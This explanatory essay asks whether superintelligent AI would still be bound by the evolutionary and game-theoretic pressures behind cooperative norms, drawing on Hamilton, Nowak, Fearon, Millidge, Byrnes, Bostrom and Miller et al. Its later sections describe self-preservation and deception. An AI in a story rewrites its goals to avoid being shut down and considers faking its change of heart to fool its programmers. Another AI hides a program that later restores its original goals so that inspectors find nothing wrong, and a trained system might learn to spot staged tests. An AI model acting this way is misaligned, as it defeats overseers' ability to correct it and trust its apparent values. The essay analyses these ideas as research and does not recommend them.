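# Would superintelligence make the constraints of evolution and game theory obsolete?

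## How evolution and game theory explain norms

Norms are rules of conduct that members of a group mostly follow and expect others to follow, such as keeping promises, sharing food, leaving neighbours' property alone and settling quarrels without killing. Evolutionary biology explains a good part of why humans have norms. So does game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other agents choose. Both explanations start from agents that compete but can sometimes do better by restraining themselves.

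A superintelligence would be an AI system far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive work, including strategy. People disagree about whether it would still have reason to follow norms. Some argue that it would need none and could escape the competition that produced them. Others argue that any agents with conflicting goals or scarce resources still face strategic constraints, however intelligent they are. The answer depends largely on where the norms came from and what keeps them in place.

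### How selection can favour helping

Without other mechanisms, natural selection works against helping others. *Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation* (Nowak, 2006) describes two types of individual. A cooperator gives up an amount *c* of its own fitness, which is roughly its number of surviving offspring, to raise someone else's by *b*. A defector gives up nothing and helps nobody. Suppose 51 of 101 individuals cooperate, everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else, *b* is 3 and *c* is 1. By Nowak's formulas, a cooperator then gains 0.5 on average and a defector gains 1.53, because defectors receive help without giving any. Defectors leave more offspring, so their share grows until no cooperators remain. This leaves everyone worse off, since each individual then gains 0 on average, whereas each would gain 2 if all cooperated.

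So helping needs some mechanism that steers its benefits back towards helpers or their genes. Kinship is the oldest and best understood. Hamilton (1963), in *The Evolution of Altruistic Behavior*, imagined a gene that inclines its bearer to help others. Such a gene spreads if the behaviour puts more copies of the gene into the next generation, whatever happens to the bearer, and relatives may well carry copies. The resulting condition, Hamilton's rule, is

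*rb* > *c*

where *r* is relatedness, the probability that two individuals share a gene by descent. It is 1/2 for full siblings and 1/8 for cousins. Suppose an animal gives up one offspring so that another animal can raise three more. If the other is a sibling, *rb* is 1.5, which exceeds the cost of 1, and the gene spreads. If the other is a cousin, *rb* is only 0.375 and the gene dies out. Hamilton's own illustration was an animal that would give its life to save more than two brothers, but not for less.

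The animal doesn't need to understand any of this. Hamilton (1964), in *The Genetical Evolution of Social Behaviour. I*, claims that each organism will come to behave as if it were trying to maximise its "inclusive fitness", a measure that includes its effects on its relatives' reproduction. Even very simple robots can evolve to behave this way. Waibel, Floreano and Keller (2011), in *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism*, simulated groups of eight robots that pushed food items towards a white wall. A tiny neural network with 33 adjustable connections steered each robot and determined whether it kept the reward for an item or gave it to the other seven. The robots that scored best passed on their connection settings, with mutations, to the next generation. The experimenters tried 25 combinations of relatedness (*r*) and cost-to-benefit ratio (*c*/*b*), and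 ran 20 populations of each for 500 generations. Sharing became common wherever *r* was greater than *c*/*b* and stayed rare wherever it was smaller.

That result is clean partly because the costs and benefits of sharing simply added together in the simulation, which they often don't do in nature. *Can Hamilton's rule be violated?* argues more generally that, on one standard way of defining costs and benefits, whether the rule holds depends on how fitness effects combine and on how the population is structured. The robot experiment still shows that selection can build helpfulness into machines if they have heritable traits.

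Humans also help people they aren't related to. Trivers (1971), in *The Evolution of Reciprocal Altruism*, proposed that this can benefit the helper if the recipient returns the help later, and if helpers stop helping those who never do. Nowak's condition is that the probability of the same two individuals meeting again must exceed *c*/*b*, the cost of helping divided by the benefit of being helped. With a benefit of 3 and a cost of 1, they must have a better than one-in-three chance of meeting again. Birds can reciprocate too. Stevens and Duque (2016) describe an experiment in which pairs of nesting flycatchers could help drive an owl away from either of two neighbouring pairs, one that had helped them before and one that had refused. Of 32 pairs, 30 helped the neighbours who had helped them, and two stayed at the nest.

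Trivers argued that a set of emotions regulates the exchange in people, including friendship, gratitude, sympathy, trust, suspicion, parts of guilt, and "moralistic aggression", the anger people feel at cheats. If he is right, much of what feels like conscience grew out of a long history of dealings in which cheats did badly. That would also explain why the feelings are so specific. For example, people resent a friend who never pays for a round of drinks far more than a stranger who never had the chance.

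Reputation allows reciprocity between people who will never meet again. A helps B, C hears about it, and C later helps A. Nowak finds that the chance of knowing someone's reputation must exceed *c*/*b*, just as the chance of meeting again must when reciprocity depends on repeated encounters. This is mentally demanding because members of the group have to keep track of dealings they took no part in and need language to spread the news, which may be why only humans seem to practice this kind of reciprocity in full.

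They also need a shared rule for deciding who deserves a good reputation, so that they can judge, for example, whether C is being mean or just in refusing to help a known cheat. *Stern-Judging* (Pacheco, Santos and Chalub, 2006) let such rules compete in an evolutionary model and found that a simple one emerged. Under this rule, a person earns a good reputation by helping someone in good standing or refusing to help someone in bad standing, and a bad reputation by doing the opposite in either case. The rule is already a norm in the full sense, because it works only if everybody expects everybody else to apply it.

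### The prisoner's dilemma

None of the mechanisms so far requires foresight. Game theory instead studies what agents would do if they foresaw everything relevant and chose their best course. Its standard test case for cooperation is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, though both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the game at the RAND Corporation in 1950, and Albert Tucker came up with the story about two prisoners that gave it its name.

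The prisoner's dilemma also applies to two neighbouring farmers, A and B. Each can leave the other's crop alone (cooperate) or steal from it at night (defect). In the table, each cell lists A's payoff first.

| | B leaves A's crop alone | B steals |
|---|---|---|
| **A leaves B's crop alone** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A steals** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If farmer B leaves farmer A's crop alone, A gets 5 by stealing and 3 by abstaining. If B steals, A gets 1 by stealing and 0 by abstaining. Stealing is better for A either way, and the same is true for B, so both steal and get 1 each when they could have had 3 each. Mutual theft is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. Mutual restraint is not an equilibrium because either farmer could gain 2 by switching to theft.

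This argument requires only that each player know its own payoffs, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) points out, so a more intelligent farmer reaches the same conclusion, perhaps faster. A farmer who could make a binding promise would be playing a different game, as would two programs that could read each other's code and so reach what game theorists call a program equilibrium. The payoffs also need not be selfish. Two charities with different causes that compete for the same donations can each do their best for their own cause and both get worse results than if they had cooperated. *Collective Action Problems*, a chapter of a textbook on AI safety, concludes that making each AI system reliable on its own does not rule out bad results from many of them acting together.

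### When the game repeats

Farmers meet repeatedly, which changes the calculation. Suppose the game repeats with no fixed end, and let δ, the discount factor, be the weight a player puts on the next round relative to the current one. It can represent either patience or the probability that there will be a next round, since the mathematics is the same. Game theorists call it "the shadow of the future". Now suppose each farmer follows a policy of permanent retaliation, leaving the other's crop alone until the other steals and then stealing every night forever. John Nash described this strategy in comments on Flood and Dresher's draft.

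A farmer who keeps to the arrangement gets 3 in every round, for a discounted total of

3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ).

A farmer who steals gets 5 tonight and then 1 in every later round, since from tomorrow both will be stealing:

5 + δ + δ² + … = 5 + δ/(1 − δ).

Honesty is at least as good as theft when the first total is no smaller than the second. Multiplying both by (1 − δ) gives 3 ≥ 5(1 − δ) + δ, which rearranges to

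δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

The top of the fraction is what a farmer gains by stealing tonight. The bottom is the difference between tonight's payoff from stealing and the payoff on each later night, when both farmers steal. With δ at 0.9, honesty is worth 30 and theft 14, so self-interest is enough to keep a farmer honest. With δ at 0.3, honesty is worth about 4.3 and theft about 5.4, so the arrangement collapses. The threat is believable because once both farmers have started stealing, neither can do better by stopping alone. *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) gives a prisoner's dilemma with the same threshold of one half.

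If we replace the farmers' payoffs with those of Nowak's cooperators and defectors, the temptation is *b*, mutual cooperation yields *b* − *c* and mutual defection yields nothing. The fraction then becomes *c*/*b*, and the condition on δ matches the condition for direct reciprocity to evolve. An animal that has never made this calculation can therefore behave the same way as an agent that makes it perfectly.

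This cooperation depends, though, on the players not knowing which round is the last. If they know that the game will run for exactly 100 rounds, they will defect in round 100, because there is no later round in which the other player could retaliate. Cooperating in round 99 therefore can't secure cooperation in round 100, so they will defect in round 99 too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to round 1. Game theorists call this backward induction, and it implies that perfectly rational players who are certain of one another's rationality will defect in every round.

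Real people seldom play that way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that in long games of known length, people behave much as they do in games of unknown length until the final few rounds. Theorists have several explanations. Players may not care about very small gains, they may be unable to carry out the full calculation, or each may think the other might be playing tit for tat, a strategy that copies the opponent's last move and that won both of Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments. Each explanation depends on some gap in the players' knowledge or ability. This counts slightly against the expectation that more intelligence will bring more cooperation, but only in games whose end is known in advance.

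### Too many equilibria

Permanent retaliation can sustain honesty between neighbours, but it can also sustain many other arrangements. A player's reservation value is the payoff it can secure whatever the others do. For each farmer this is 1, the result of stealing every night. According to the folk theorem for repeated games, any feasible combination of average payoffs that gives every player more than its reservation value can arise in a Nash equilibrium, provided the players discount the future little enough. In the proof, as in the farmers' case, the players keep to an agreed pattern of play, and if one of them departs from it, the others hold that player down to its reservation value from then on. A patient player would therefore lose more by departing than it would gain.

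One objection to the theorem is that punishing can hurt the punisher too, so a threat of endless punishment may be a bluff. Fudenberg and Maskin proved that in two-player games the theorem still holds when threats must be credible. In their proof, punishments last a limited time, and anyone who fails to carry them out is punished in turn.

This permits unfair arrangements, such as one in which A steals from B on odd nights and B never steals. A averages 4 a night and B averages 1.5. If B rebels, both will steal forever and B will get 1 a night, so a patient B goes along with it. Endless mutual theft is also an equilibrium, however patient the farmers are. So is taking turns, with each farmer stealing on alternate nights. Taking turns needs a discount factor of only 0.25, so it is easier to sustain than honesty.

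The theory of repeated games explains how a norm can persist once people expect it, but it does much less to explain why a group has that norm rather than a worse one. Patient and highly intelligent players could be stuck in an exploitative arrangement if each were already making its best response to the others, and no single player could escape by reasoning harder.

### Three kinds of constraint

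People arguing about superintelligence often use "constraint" for three different things, all of which may apply to a farmer who never steals from the neighbour. The first is an inherited disposition, a tendency such as guilt, loyalty or anger that evolution or training has built into an agent. The farmer would be ashamed to steal even if nobody saw. The second is a strategic incentive, a reason to act that comes from how other agents will respond, whatever the agent's own dispositions. The neighbour would steal back or tell the village. The third is selection pressure, the tendency of agents that survive and copy themselves better to become more common, whether or not anyone intends it. If the village drives thieves off the land and the young imitate the farmers who prosper, honest households will multiply.

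In a settled village all of these recommend the same act, which makes them easy to confuse. They come apart when circumstances change.

If the neighbour is emigrating tomorrow, has left some grain in the barn, and will never find out who took it, the farmer no longer has an incentive to leave it alone but would still feel ashamed to take it. One of the rare farmers who feel no shame would still leave the grain alone if the neighbour were watchful and well armed. If a railway then brings buyers from the city who pay cash for grain without asking whose field it came from, thieves grow rich and the young start to copy them. Selection now favours theft. The old farmer still feels shame and still has this particular neighbour to fear, but there will be fewer such farmers in each generation.

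The robots that evolved to share had inherited a disposition to do so, produced by selection pressure. They had no strategic incentive to share, because none of them could remember what another robot had done, let alone respond to it. Two perfectly rational players in the repeated game, by contrast, have an incentive to cooperate and need no conscience or evolutionary history to do so.

Showing that an AI system is free of one constraint therefore doesn't show that it is free of the others. For example, a system that feels no guilt may still face retaliation from its neighbours, and one that treats others well may be outcompeted by less considerate systems that copy themselves faster.

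### Superintelligence, rivals and goals

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) defines intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A superintelligence has far more of that skill than any human, but the definition doesn't specify what it wants or whether other powerful agents exist. A singleton is a single decision-maker at the top level that no rival can challenge, so a superintelligent singleton could set policy for the whole world on its own. In a multipolar world, several agents have enough power to affect one another. The distinction matters because the prisoner's dilemma and the folk theorem both need at least two players.

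Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that nearly any level of intelligence can be combined with nearly any final goal, which is a goal an agent wants for its own sake. A superintelligence could care about human welfare, or only about calculating the digits of pi. Bostrom allows some exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and an intelligent system that urgently wants to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis is only about what is possible, so some goals may still be more likely than others, or easier to build in.

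Bostrom's thesis is about dispositions, in the sense used above. He says that intelligent aliens from a social species might well have loyalty to their group, resentment of free-riders and some concern for reputation, because evolution would have shaped them too. An artificial mind need not have any of these, "not even to the slightest degree", although one copied from a human brain might inherit human motives. If he is right, intelligence alone does not guarantee a conscience.

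Bostrom also argues that agents with very different final goals will tend to want some of the same things as means to those goals, above all resources and their own survival. Two superintelligences with unrelated, harmless-sounding goals could therefore compete for the same matter and energy. Most of Bostrom's examples concern an agent with no serious rival. He concedes that for superintelligences that might have powerful rivals, strategic considerations complicate the analysis "in ways that we do not currently fully comprehend".

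## The argument that norms are shortcuts for limited minds

Suppose Bostrom is right that an artificial mind need not have any guilt or loyalty. It might still adopt norms for practical reasons, as a newcomer to a village picks up the local customs because that is easier than quarrelling. One argument denies that a superintelligence would do even that:

1. Norms such as "do not steal" compress the game theory of cooperation into rules that give the right answer in most cases.
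2. Agents need such rules only because they cannot work out each case.
3. A superintelligence could work out each case.
4. So a superintelligence would need no norms.

The conclusion rests on the idea that a rule adds nothing to a complete calculation when the two agree. When they differ, as with the grain that the emigrating neighbour left in the barn, the agent loses something by obeying the rule.

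The idea that norms are strategy condensed into simple rules is older than the argument. Slate Star Codex's *Value Differences As Differently Crystallized Metaphysical Heuristics* points out that anyone who lives with others has to decide what to punish and what signals to send, and that even scholars rarely know how to apply their theories to such questions. People therefore use rules of thumb. Evolution supplied some as instincts, children absorb others very early, and cultures develop the rest.

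### Millidge's six conditions

The AI researcher Beren Millidge gives the fullest statement of the argument in *Transcript of Beren Millidge’s Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*, a talk from December 2025. Millidge spends most of the talk arguing that human values arose from competition, because groups that cooperate beat individuals who fight each other, and that a world of many competing AI systems might therefore produce similar values again. Scott Alexander had argued in his essay "Meditations on Moloch" that competition would erode such values. Millidge does not predict that norms will vanish, but thinks competition would produce similar values only under six conditions, and AI might break several of them.

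Agents must have roughly equal power, so that a coalition can restrain any one of them. Millidge distinguishes being more powerful than any other agent from being more powerful than all the others combined. An AI with 30 per cent of the world's military strength, facing seven others with 10 per cent each, is stronger than any rival but still has to worry about all of them together.

Agents must also have something to gain from dealing with others. Humans want many things at different times, which leaves plenty of room for trade. An AI that wanted only paperclips and one that wanted only staplers would have much less to offer each other.

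Many human values serve a purpose only if agents can cheat and need to police cheating. Millidge, for example, explains anger as a way of punishing cheats, and envy as a check on anyone becoming too powerful. If AI systems could read one another's thoughts so well that nobody could cheat, these values would lose their purpose, which Millidge thinks might be a good thing.

Agents need memory and ways to communicate too, and AI systems could easily do better than humans at both. They might remember a betrayal from 60 years ago and share their internal states directly instead of putting everything into words. Millidge also says that a forgiving version of tit for tat is the best strategy in repeated dealings, which is too strong because the best strategy depends on what the other players do.

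The last condition is limited computation. People cannot work out the consequences of every possible theft, so they settle for the rule "thou shalt not steal". If AI systems can work them out, Millidge says, they may have no values in the moral philosopher's sense, only "the endless calculation of when is the optimal time to defect".

Millidge adds that the optimal time may be never. If computation became abundant and the other conditions still held, plenty of cooperation would remain. Two patient farmers would still gain more from honesty than from theft, however often they recalculated. So the argument implies only that a superintelligence would treat honesty as a policy to review case by case, and its neighbours might not notice the difference for years.

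Even a superintelligence probably could not work out every case. Millidge compares the full calculation to Monte Carlo tree search, a method in which a program plays out many possible continuations of a game. The first programs to beat human champions at Go used this method, but they also relied on learned judgements about which positions looked promising, because there are far too many possible games to search them all. Dealings among several superintelligences would be even harder to calculate, since each would have to predict rivals that were also predicting it. A superintelligence would therefore probably keep some shortcuts, but they could be much more precise than "do not steal", and it would have no reason to keep one that had stopped working.

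A more basic problem is that norms carry information that calculation cannot supply. In the stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag together, or either can catch a hare alone. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, a shared stag is worth 4 to each hunter, a hare is worth 3, and a hunter who goes after the stag alone gets nothing. If *p* is the probability that the other hunter goes for the stag, hunting stag is worth 4*p* on average, so it beats the hare only when *p* is above 0.75. But the payoffs do not determine *p*. Both hunting stag and both hunting hare are Nash equilibria, and unlimited computing power does not help a hunter who knows only the payoffs predict which one will occur.

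A norm of hunting stag settles what the hunters will hunt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game theory and Ethics* (2004) describes this as the function of norms in evolutionary game theory, to select one stable equilibrium where there are several. Two superintelligent hunters who could talk would agree to hunt stag. Thousands of them, with no time to renegotiate before every hunt, would want a standing rule that most followed and expected the others to follow. That rule would be a norm even if none of them felt strongly about it.

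### Habits and built-in caring

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied to Millidge in the comments on the website LessWrong. He thinks the talk conflates two distinctions. The first is whether people care about something, such as friendship, for its own sake or as a means to something else. The second is whether they act on a conclusion they reached years ago or work it out again. If one person keeps promises out of habit, having once noticed that it benefits them, and another recalculates every time, they differ only in when they do the thinking.

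Byrnes argues that such learned habits are extremely fragile. As a child he learned to ask his parents to drive him places, and he dropped the habit almost as soon as it stopped being useful. He used one kind of appointment calendar for five years, then switched when someone suggested a better one. This takes no special intelligence, since everybody revises such rules all the time. Caring that evolution has built in is far more robust, and people do not stop loving a friend when they find that the friendship no longer benefits them.

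A strategic mind can cooperate without friendship. An agent that recalculates will betray its partner as soon as the alliance stops benefiting it, and an agent that cooperates from habit will do so a little later, when the idea occurs to it. Byrnes sees no moral difference between them and calls neither a real friend. He also thinks a trained AI that was good enough at strategy would not need curiosity, play or anger, because it could work out when exploring or punishing would be useful.

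The shortcut argument is stronger against norms that agents follow out of habit than against norms they follow because they care about others. It assumes that agents follow norms for their own advantage. A farmer who cares about the neighbour's children avoids stealing their dinner for their sake, not as a rule of thumb for personal gain. Unlimited computing power would only make the farmer better at ensuring that they are fed.

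What an AI system learns from training therefore matters a good deal. If developers reward it for treating people well, it may come to care about people, or it may learn that treating people well is rewarding. Both kinds of system behave the same way as long as good treatment is rewarded, but greater intelligence would make their behaviour diverge. A system that cares about people would get better at helping them. It would also have a reason to protect its caring, since a future self without it would do worse by the system's present standards. If the system had learned only the habit, it would get better at noticing when good treatment no longer benefited it. Good conduct in everyday use is thus weak evidence about which system the developers have built. Situations in which the system could benefit from mistreating people without being noticed are more informative, but a strategic system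 might realise that they were staged.

Byrnes also denies that competition, or any other natural force, reliably produces goodness. Millidge mostly agrees, but replies that competition can produce it and did in human evolution, and that cooperation among AI systems need not include humans. Another commenter compares such systems to corporations, which have reputations and keep agreements, though a world containing only corporations would be dead.

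### Norms as visible commitments

A disposition to follow a norm can be useful because other people can see it, as well as because of the acts it leads to. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a traveller whose car breaks down in the desert at night. The only other driver around would give him a lift in return for a large reward, but the money is at the traveller's home. Once they get there, the traveller will have nothing to gain by paying. A driver who can see how the traveller makes decisions will therefore leave him behind if he decides each case on its merits, but take him home if he cannot bring himself to break a promise.

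David Hume described the same trap in the eighteenth century. One farmer's corn is ripe today and his neighbour's will be ripe tomorrow. Both would gain if they helped each other, but whoever receives help first has no reason to return it. Neither helps, and both lose their harvests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows that clear thinking makes this worse, because the farmer who would have to help first refuses when he works out that the other won't help him back.

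The economist Robert Frank used this sort of problem to explain the emotions. Frank (1987), in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, modelled tastes that develop because they help people commit to acts that will look unattractive later. A blush may give away a lie and embarrass the liar, but a reputation for blushing is a great advantage when others are looking for someone to trust. Frank extended the idea in a book the following year. Collins (2012), in *Robert Frank's Passions Within Reason*, summarises the book's argument that guilt holds people back from cheating and anger drives them to punish cheats, even when a cool calculation favours doing otherwise.

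Frank's book opens with a massacre in the feud between the Hatfields and the McCoys, two American families. The killers were acting against their own interests, but Prospect's *Virtue is a grace* explains that Frank's theory depends on the difference between immediate self-interest and ultimate reward. Revenge may be ruinous once somebody has attacked you, but a reputation for taking revenge regardless may deter people from attacking.

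In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier developed a similar idea into a theory of rational choice. He contrasted a "straightforward maximiser", who picks whatever act is best at each moment, with a "constrained maximiser", who cooperates with others of the same disposition even when they could gain more by defecting. Gauthier argued that it is rational to be a constrained maximiser if others can at least sometimes tell which kind of agent one is.

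The farmers' payoffs show how well they need to see. Suppose reliable partners find one another and get 3 each. A would-be cheat tries to join them. With probability *d* they spot the cheat and refuse to cooperate, so the cheat gets 1. Otherwise the cheat exploits them and gets 5. The cheat's average is

5(1 − *d*) + *d* = 5 − 4*d*.

Reliability has the higher payoff when 3 > 5 − 4*d*, or when *d* is above 0.5. Cheating yields 1.8 if partners spot 80 per cent of cheats and 3.8 if they spot 30 per cent. The threshold matches that for the discount factor in the repeated game, because the temptation is again 2 and exposure again lowers the payoff by 4. But here the punishment comes before the cheating, so reliability can have the higher payoff even between agents who will never meet again.

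That calculation flatters reliability, since it assumes that reliable agents meet only one another. Suppose instead that they make up a share *r* of the population and everyone meets at random. A reliable agent now sometimes meets a cheat, and gets 1 if it spots the cheat and 0 if it doesn't. Working through the averages, reliability pays when

*d* > (1 + *r*)/(1 + 3*r*).

When nearly everyone is reliable, the level of detection a reliable agent needs to break even is still about 0.5. It rises to 0.6 when half are reliable and to about 0.85 when only a tenth are. A lone reliable agent among cheats would need almost perfect judgement. So a community of honest agents can sustain itself at levels of detection too low for honesty to get started among cheats.

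Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, allowed for such accidental exploitation and still found a flaw in Gauthier's argument, which may work only for a single rational agent who enters a population of simple rule-followers. If everyone else is also choosing a disposition strategically, the newcomer cannot treat their dispositions as fixed.

Other critics accept that it can be rational to make oneself irrational, but deny that this makes the later act rational. They think the traveller who pays up at home is still making a mistake, even though he benefits from being disposed to make it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most game theorists think standard theory can handle such cases by treating the choice of disposition as an earlier move in a larger game. Some AI researchers instead favour functional decision theory, on which an agent should choose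 as if it were settling what its own decision procedure does wherever anyone runs or predicts it. A traveller who followed this theory would pay without any inner compulsion, because the driver's prediction depended on the same procedure.

Which of these views is right hardly matters for the shortcut argument, because on all of them an agent in the desert does better if others can see that it won't simply take the best option available at each moment. More computing power would help a superintelligence understand this, but understanding it would not be enough to get a lift.

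The same encyclopedia entry compares two merchants, one who is honest because cheating is unprofitable and one who is honest by character. The two are usually equivalent in models of reputation, where a reputation is only a record of past moves. Customers who can tell them apart will trust only the second merchant when cheating would go unnoticed.

### Would superintelligence expose cheats or hide them?

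Honest dispositions are more valuable when *d* is higher, and there are reasons to expect intelligence either to raise *d* or to lower it. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis*, argue that a powerful AI would have trouble hiding what it wants, because its choices would reveal its goals to observers of similar intelligence unless it acted at random. An AI spread across light years would also have to store its code in many places and keep its deceptions consistent between them. An AI that wanted others to trust it could rewrite itself so that its goals were easier to read, or let others inspect its code. Millidge likewise expects AI systems to monitor one another far better than humans monitor each other, since humans have little more than behaviour and facial expressions to go on.

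An AI would do even better, however, if it could appear trustworthy without being so. Miller and colleagues suggest that it might change its goals but first hide a program that later changes them back. Anyone who inspected the goals in the meantime would find nothing wrong. Other agents would know about this trick and look for evidence that is hard to fake. A blush is good evidence because people cannot control it. A superintelligence with complete control over what it shows others has nothing like a blush, and would have to find a substitute that it could not manipulate.

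The value of *d* depends on how skilled the concealer is relative to the inspector, so making both smarter does not necessarily raise or lower it. A superintelligence would probably be better at concealing than humans would be at inspecting. This would be a problem for an honest superintelligence too, because humans could not distinguish it from a dishonest one.

Suspicion favors reliability only if partners can tell reliable agents from unreliable ones. If partners wrongly turn away a reliable agent with probability *m*, leaving it with a payoff of 1, its average payoff falls to 3 − 2*m*, and reliability does better than unreliability only if *d* exceeds 0.5 + *m*/2. If partners can't tell agents apart and refuse a fixed share of everyone, *m* equals *d*, and reliability never does better, however large that share is.

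### An AI that rewrites its own goals

If a superintelligence could benefit from having a trustworthy character, it might decide to acquire one. Miller and colleagues argue that it could even change its final goals for this reason. Ordinarily an agent has a strong reason not to change them. An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible would decide against switching its goal to thumbtacks, because it would then make fewer paperclips. The exception is when the change itself makes others behave differently.

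Their paper begins with a story about such an AI. It has reached roughly human intelligence, and its nervous programmers may turn it off. It considers promising to look after them, but realises that it would break the promise as soon as it stopped fearing them, and that they probably realise this too. So it rewrites itself to give equal weight to paperclips and to its programmers' wishes, because it expects to make more paperclips that way than if they shut it down. Later it adds the wishes of the rest of humanity, giving each of the three a third of the weight. When it finally becomes powerful enough to turn everyone into paperclips, it no longer wants to. The traveller in the desert needed to be someone who would pay, and this AI has similarly made itself into something that will keep its side of the deal.

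An AI would usually change its own goals only if it expects the change to serve its present goals, it cares how other agents will treat it, and those agents can observe at least part of the change. An AI far more powerful than everyone around it would not care how they treat it, so it would keep its original goals. One that faces a few powerful agents would make some changes, and one in extreme competition with its equals might give up nearly everything it originally wanted.

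An AI's ability to rewrite itself weakens reputation as an alternative to such drastic measures. An AI that breaks its word can later win back trust by visibly giving itself a strong aversion to lying. It therefore loses less by cheating, and others have less reason to rely on its concern for its reputation. An AI is also under pressure to make the change, because once everybody knows that it could bind itself to honesty, others will take its failure to do so as a sign that it intends to cheat.

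Complete honesty would not always be wise, however. Miller and colleagues imagine an AI defending a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. An attacker who knows the castle is strong will leave it alone, one who knows it is weak will destroy it, and one who is unsure will only raid the surrounding fields. If everyone knows that the AI cannot lie, it will announce strength whenever it can, so its silence reveals weakness and it loses the castle half the time. If everyone knows that it can lie, the attacker ignores what it says and always raids. Suppose a raid does 10 units of damage and losing the castle does 100. The AI that cannot lie then loses 50 on average, and the one that can lie loses 10.

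Changing its goals could also help an agent bargain. If two agents must agree on how to split $100 or get nothing, one that would visibly hate to receive less than $80 will probably get $80. If both agents are like this, they will get nothing. An AI could also protect itself from blackmail by giving itself a strong aversion to giving in, but it would first have to define blackmail in a way that excludes ordinary trade, since a barista also withholds a coffee until the customer pays.

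The paper's most radical claim is about what it calls hyper-competitive environments, where many AI systems compete for resources they need to survive. The AIs all have the same technology, falling slightly behind is fatal, and they do not coordinate to ease the competition. Every day each AI meets another at random and plays a game resembling a prisoner's dilemma, in which they can reliably agree to cooperate only by showing the right goals. Let *p* be the share of an AI's goals that it devotes to influencing others in this way, with the rest left for whatever it originally wanted, such as paperclips. If a higher *p* always brings in more resources, an AI with a *p* of 0.6 loses to one with 0.61, which loses to one with a still higher *p*, until all the survivors have a *p* close to 1.

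They would all be better off if they agreed on a maximum. But each could gain by secretly exceeding it, perhaps in a way that only one useful neighbour could see, so keeping the agreement would itself be a prisoner's dilemma. The surviving systems might not all have the same goals. If aggressive agents do well against passive ones but ruin themselves fighting each other, both kinds will persist.

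An AI might try to limit the damage to its original goals by refusing any change that those goals would count as a loss. Without that safeguard, a series of sensible changes can end badly. In one of the paper's examples, a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser form an alliance, and each adopts half of the other's goal. They then meet a powerful AI that loves thumbtacks and detests paperclips, and it threatens war unless they do the same. They agree because the extra thumbtacks make the change worthwhile under their new, mixed goals, and the former paperclip maximiser ends up hating paperclips. The safeguard would have prevented this, but it would have made the AI a less trustworthy ally, since its partners would know that it still judged changes by its old goal.

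Despite the paper's title, this leaves most of Bostrom's orthogonality thesis intact. Miller and colleagues distinguish a strong version, in which every pairing of intelligence and goal is possible in every environment, from a weak version, in which each pairing is possible in some environment. Their examples count only against the strong version. The examples are also thought experiments, and the result for extreme competition depends heavily on the assumption that placing a little more weight on influencing others is always an advantage.

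Still, the paper exposes a gap in the shortcut argument. A superintelligence that could work out every case might conclude that it should stop deciding case by case, at least towards agents who are powerful enough to matter and perceptive enough to notice. Humans might not remain powerful or perceptive enough for long. The AI in the story considered faking its change of heart, and decided against it only because it thought it was not yet intelligent enough to have a good chance of fooling the programmers.

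## Why rational agents with conflicting goals can still fight

Two superintelligences that don't trust each other could still have good reason not to fight, since war destroys things that both could use. Some people who write about AI conclude that sufficiently rational agents would never go to war. They would work out each side's odds of winning, divide whatever is in dispute in that proportion, and keep what the fighting would have destroyed. If that is right, a war can start only when at least one side has misjudged its chances, which superintelligences would rarely do.

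The usual reply comes from a political science paper, *Rationalist Explanations for War*, in which Fearon (1995) asked why states run by rational leaders ever fight when war harms both sides. He agreed that there is nearly always a settlement both would prefer to war, but he found two reasons they might not reach it even if nobody makes a mistake.

### The settlement that both sides prefer

Suppose A and B dispute a territory worth 1. If they fight, A has a 0.6 probability of winning all of it, B has a 0.4 probability, and each side loses 0.1 from the fighting itself. War is then worth 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 to A and 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 to B. A prefers any share above 0.5 to fighting, and B prefers any share above 0.3, which leaves A less than 0.7. Both sides therefore prefer any division that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7 to war. The width of this bargaining range, 0.2, equals their combined losses from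 the fighting itself.

Fearon's result assumes that neither side enjoys gambling for its own sake and that they can divide the prize finely enough. Some prizes, such as a throne or a holy site, seem impossible to divide, but the rivals can often add money to the deal, link it to another dispute or draw lots. Mafia families have used lotteries to share out construction contracts. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argues that indivisible prizes are therefore not a separate cause of war. Both sides still prefer some agreement to fighting, but nothing makes the loser of the lottery accept the result.

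### When each side has secrets

The first of Fearon's two reasons is private information: facts about an agent's strength or resolve that its rivals cannot check. Suppose everybody knows that A has a 0.6 chance of winning a war, but A does not know how much the war would harm B. A thinks there is a three-in-four chance that the harm would be 0.3 and a one-in-four chance that it would be only 0.1. A makes a single demand, and B either accepts it or fights.

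If A demands 0.7, B accepts in both cases, because the 0.3 that remains is at least as good as war. If A demands 0.9, B accepts when war would cost it 0.3 and fights when war would cost it 0.1. A then gets

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.8

on average. So a rational A demands 0.9 and takes a one-in-four chance of war.

A could have guaranteed peace by asking for 0.6, its probability of winning, since B would always rather accept that than fight. Rational agents were supposed to choose this split, but A turns it down because gambling on a larger share is worth more on average. A's estimates are all correct, yet one time in four it ends up in a war that leaves both sides worse off than a settlement would have.

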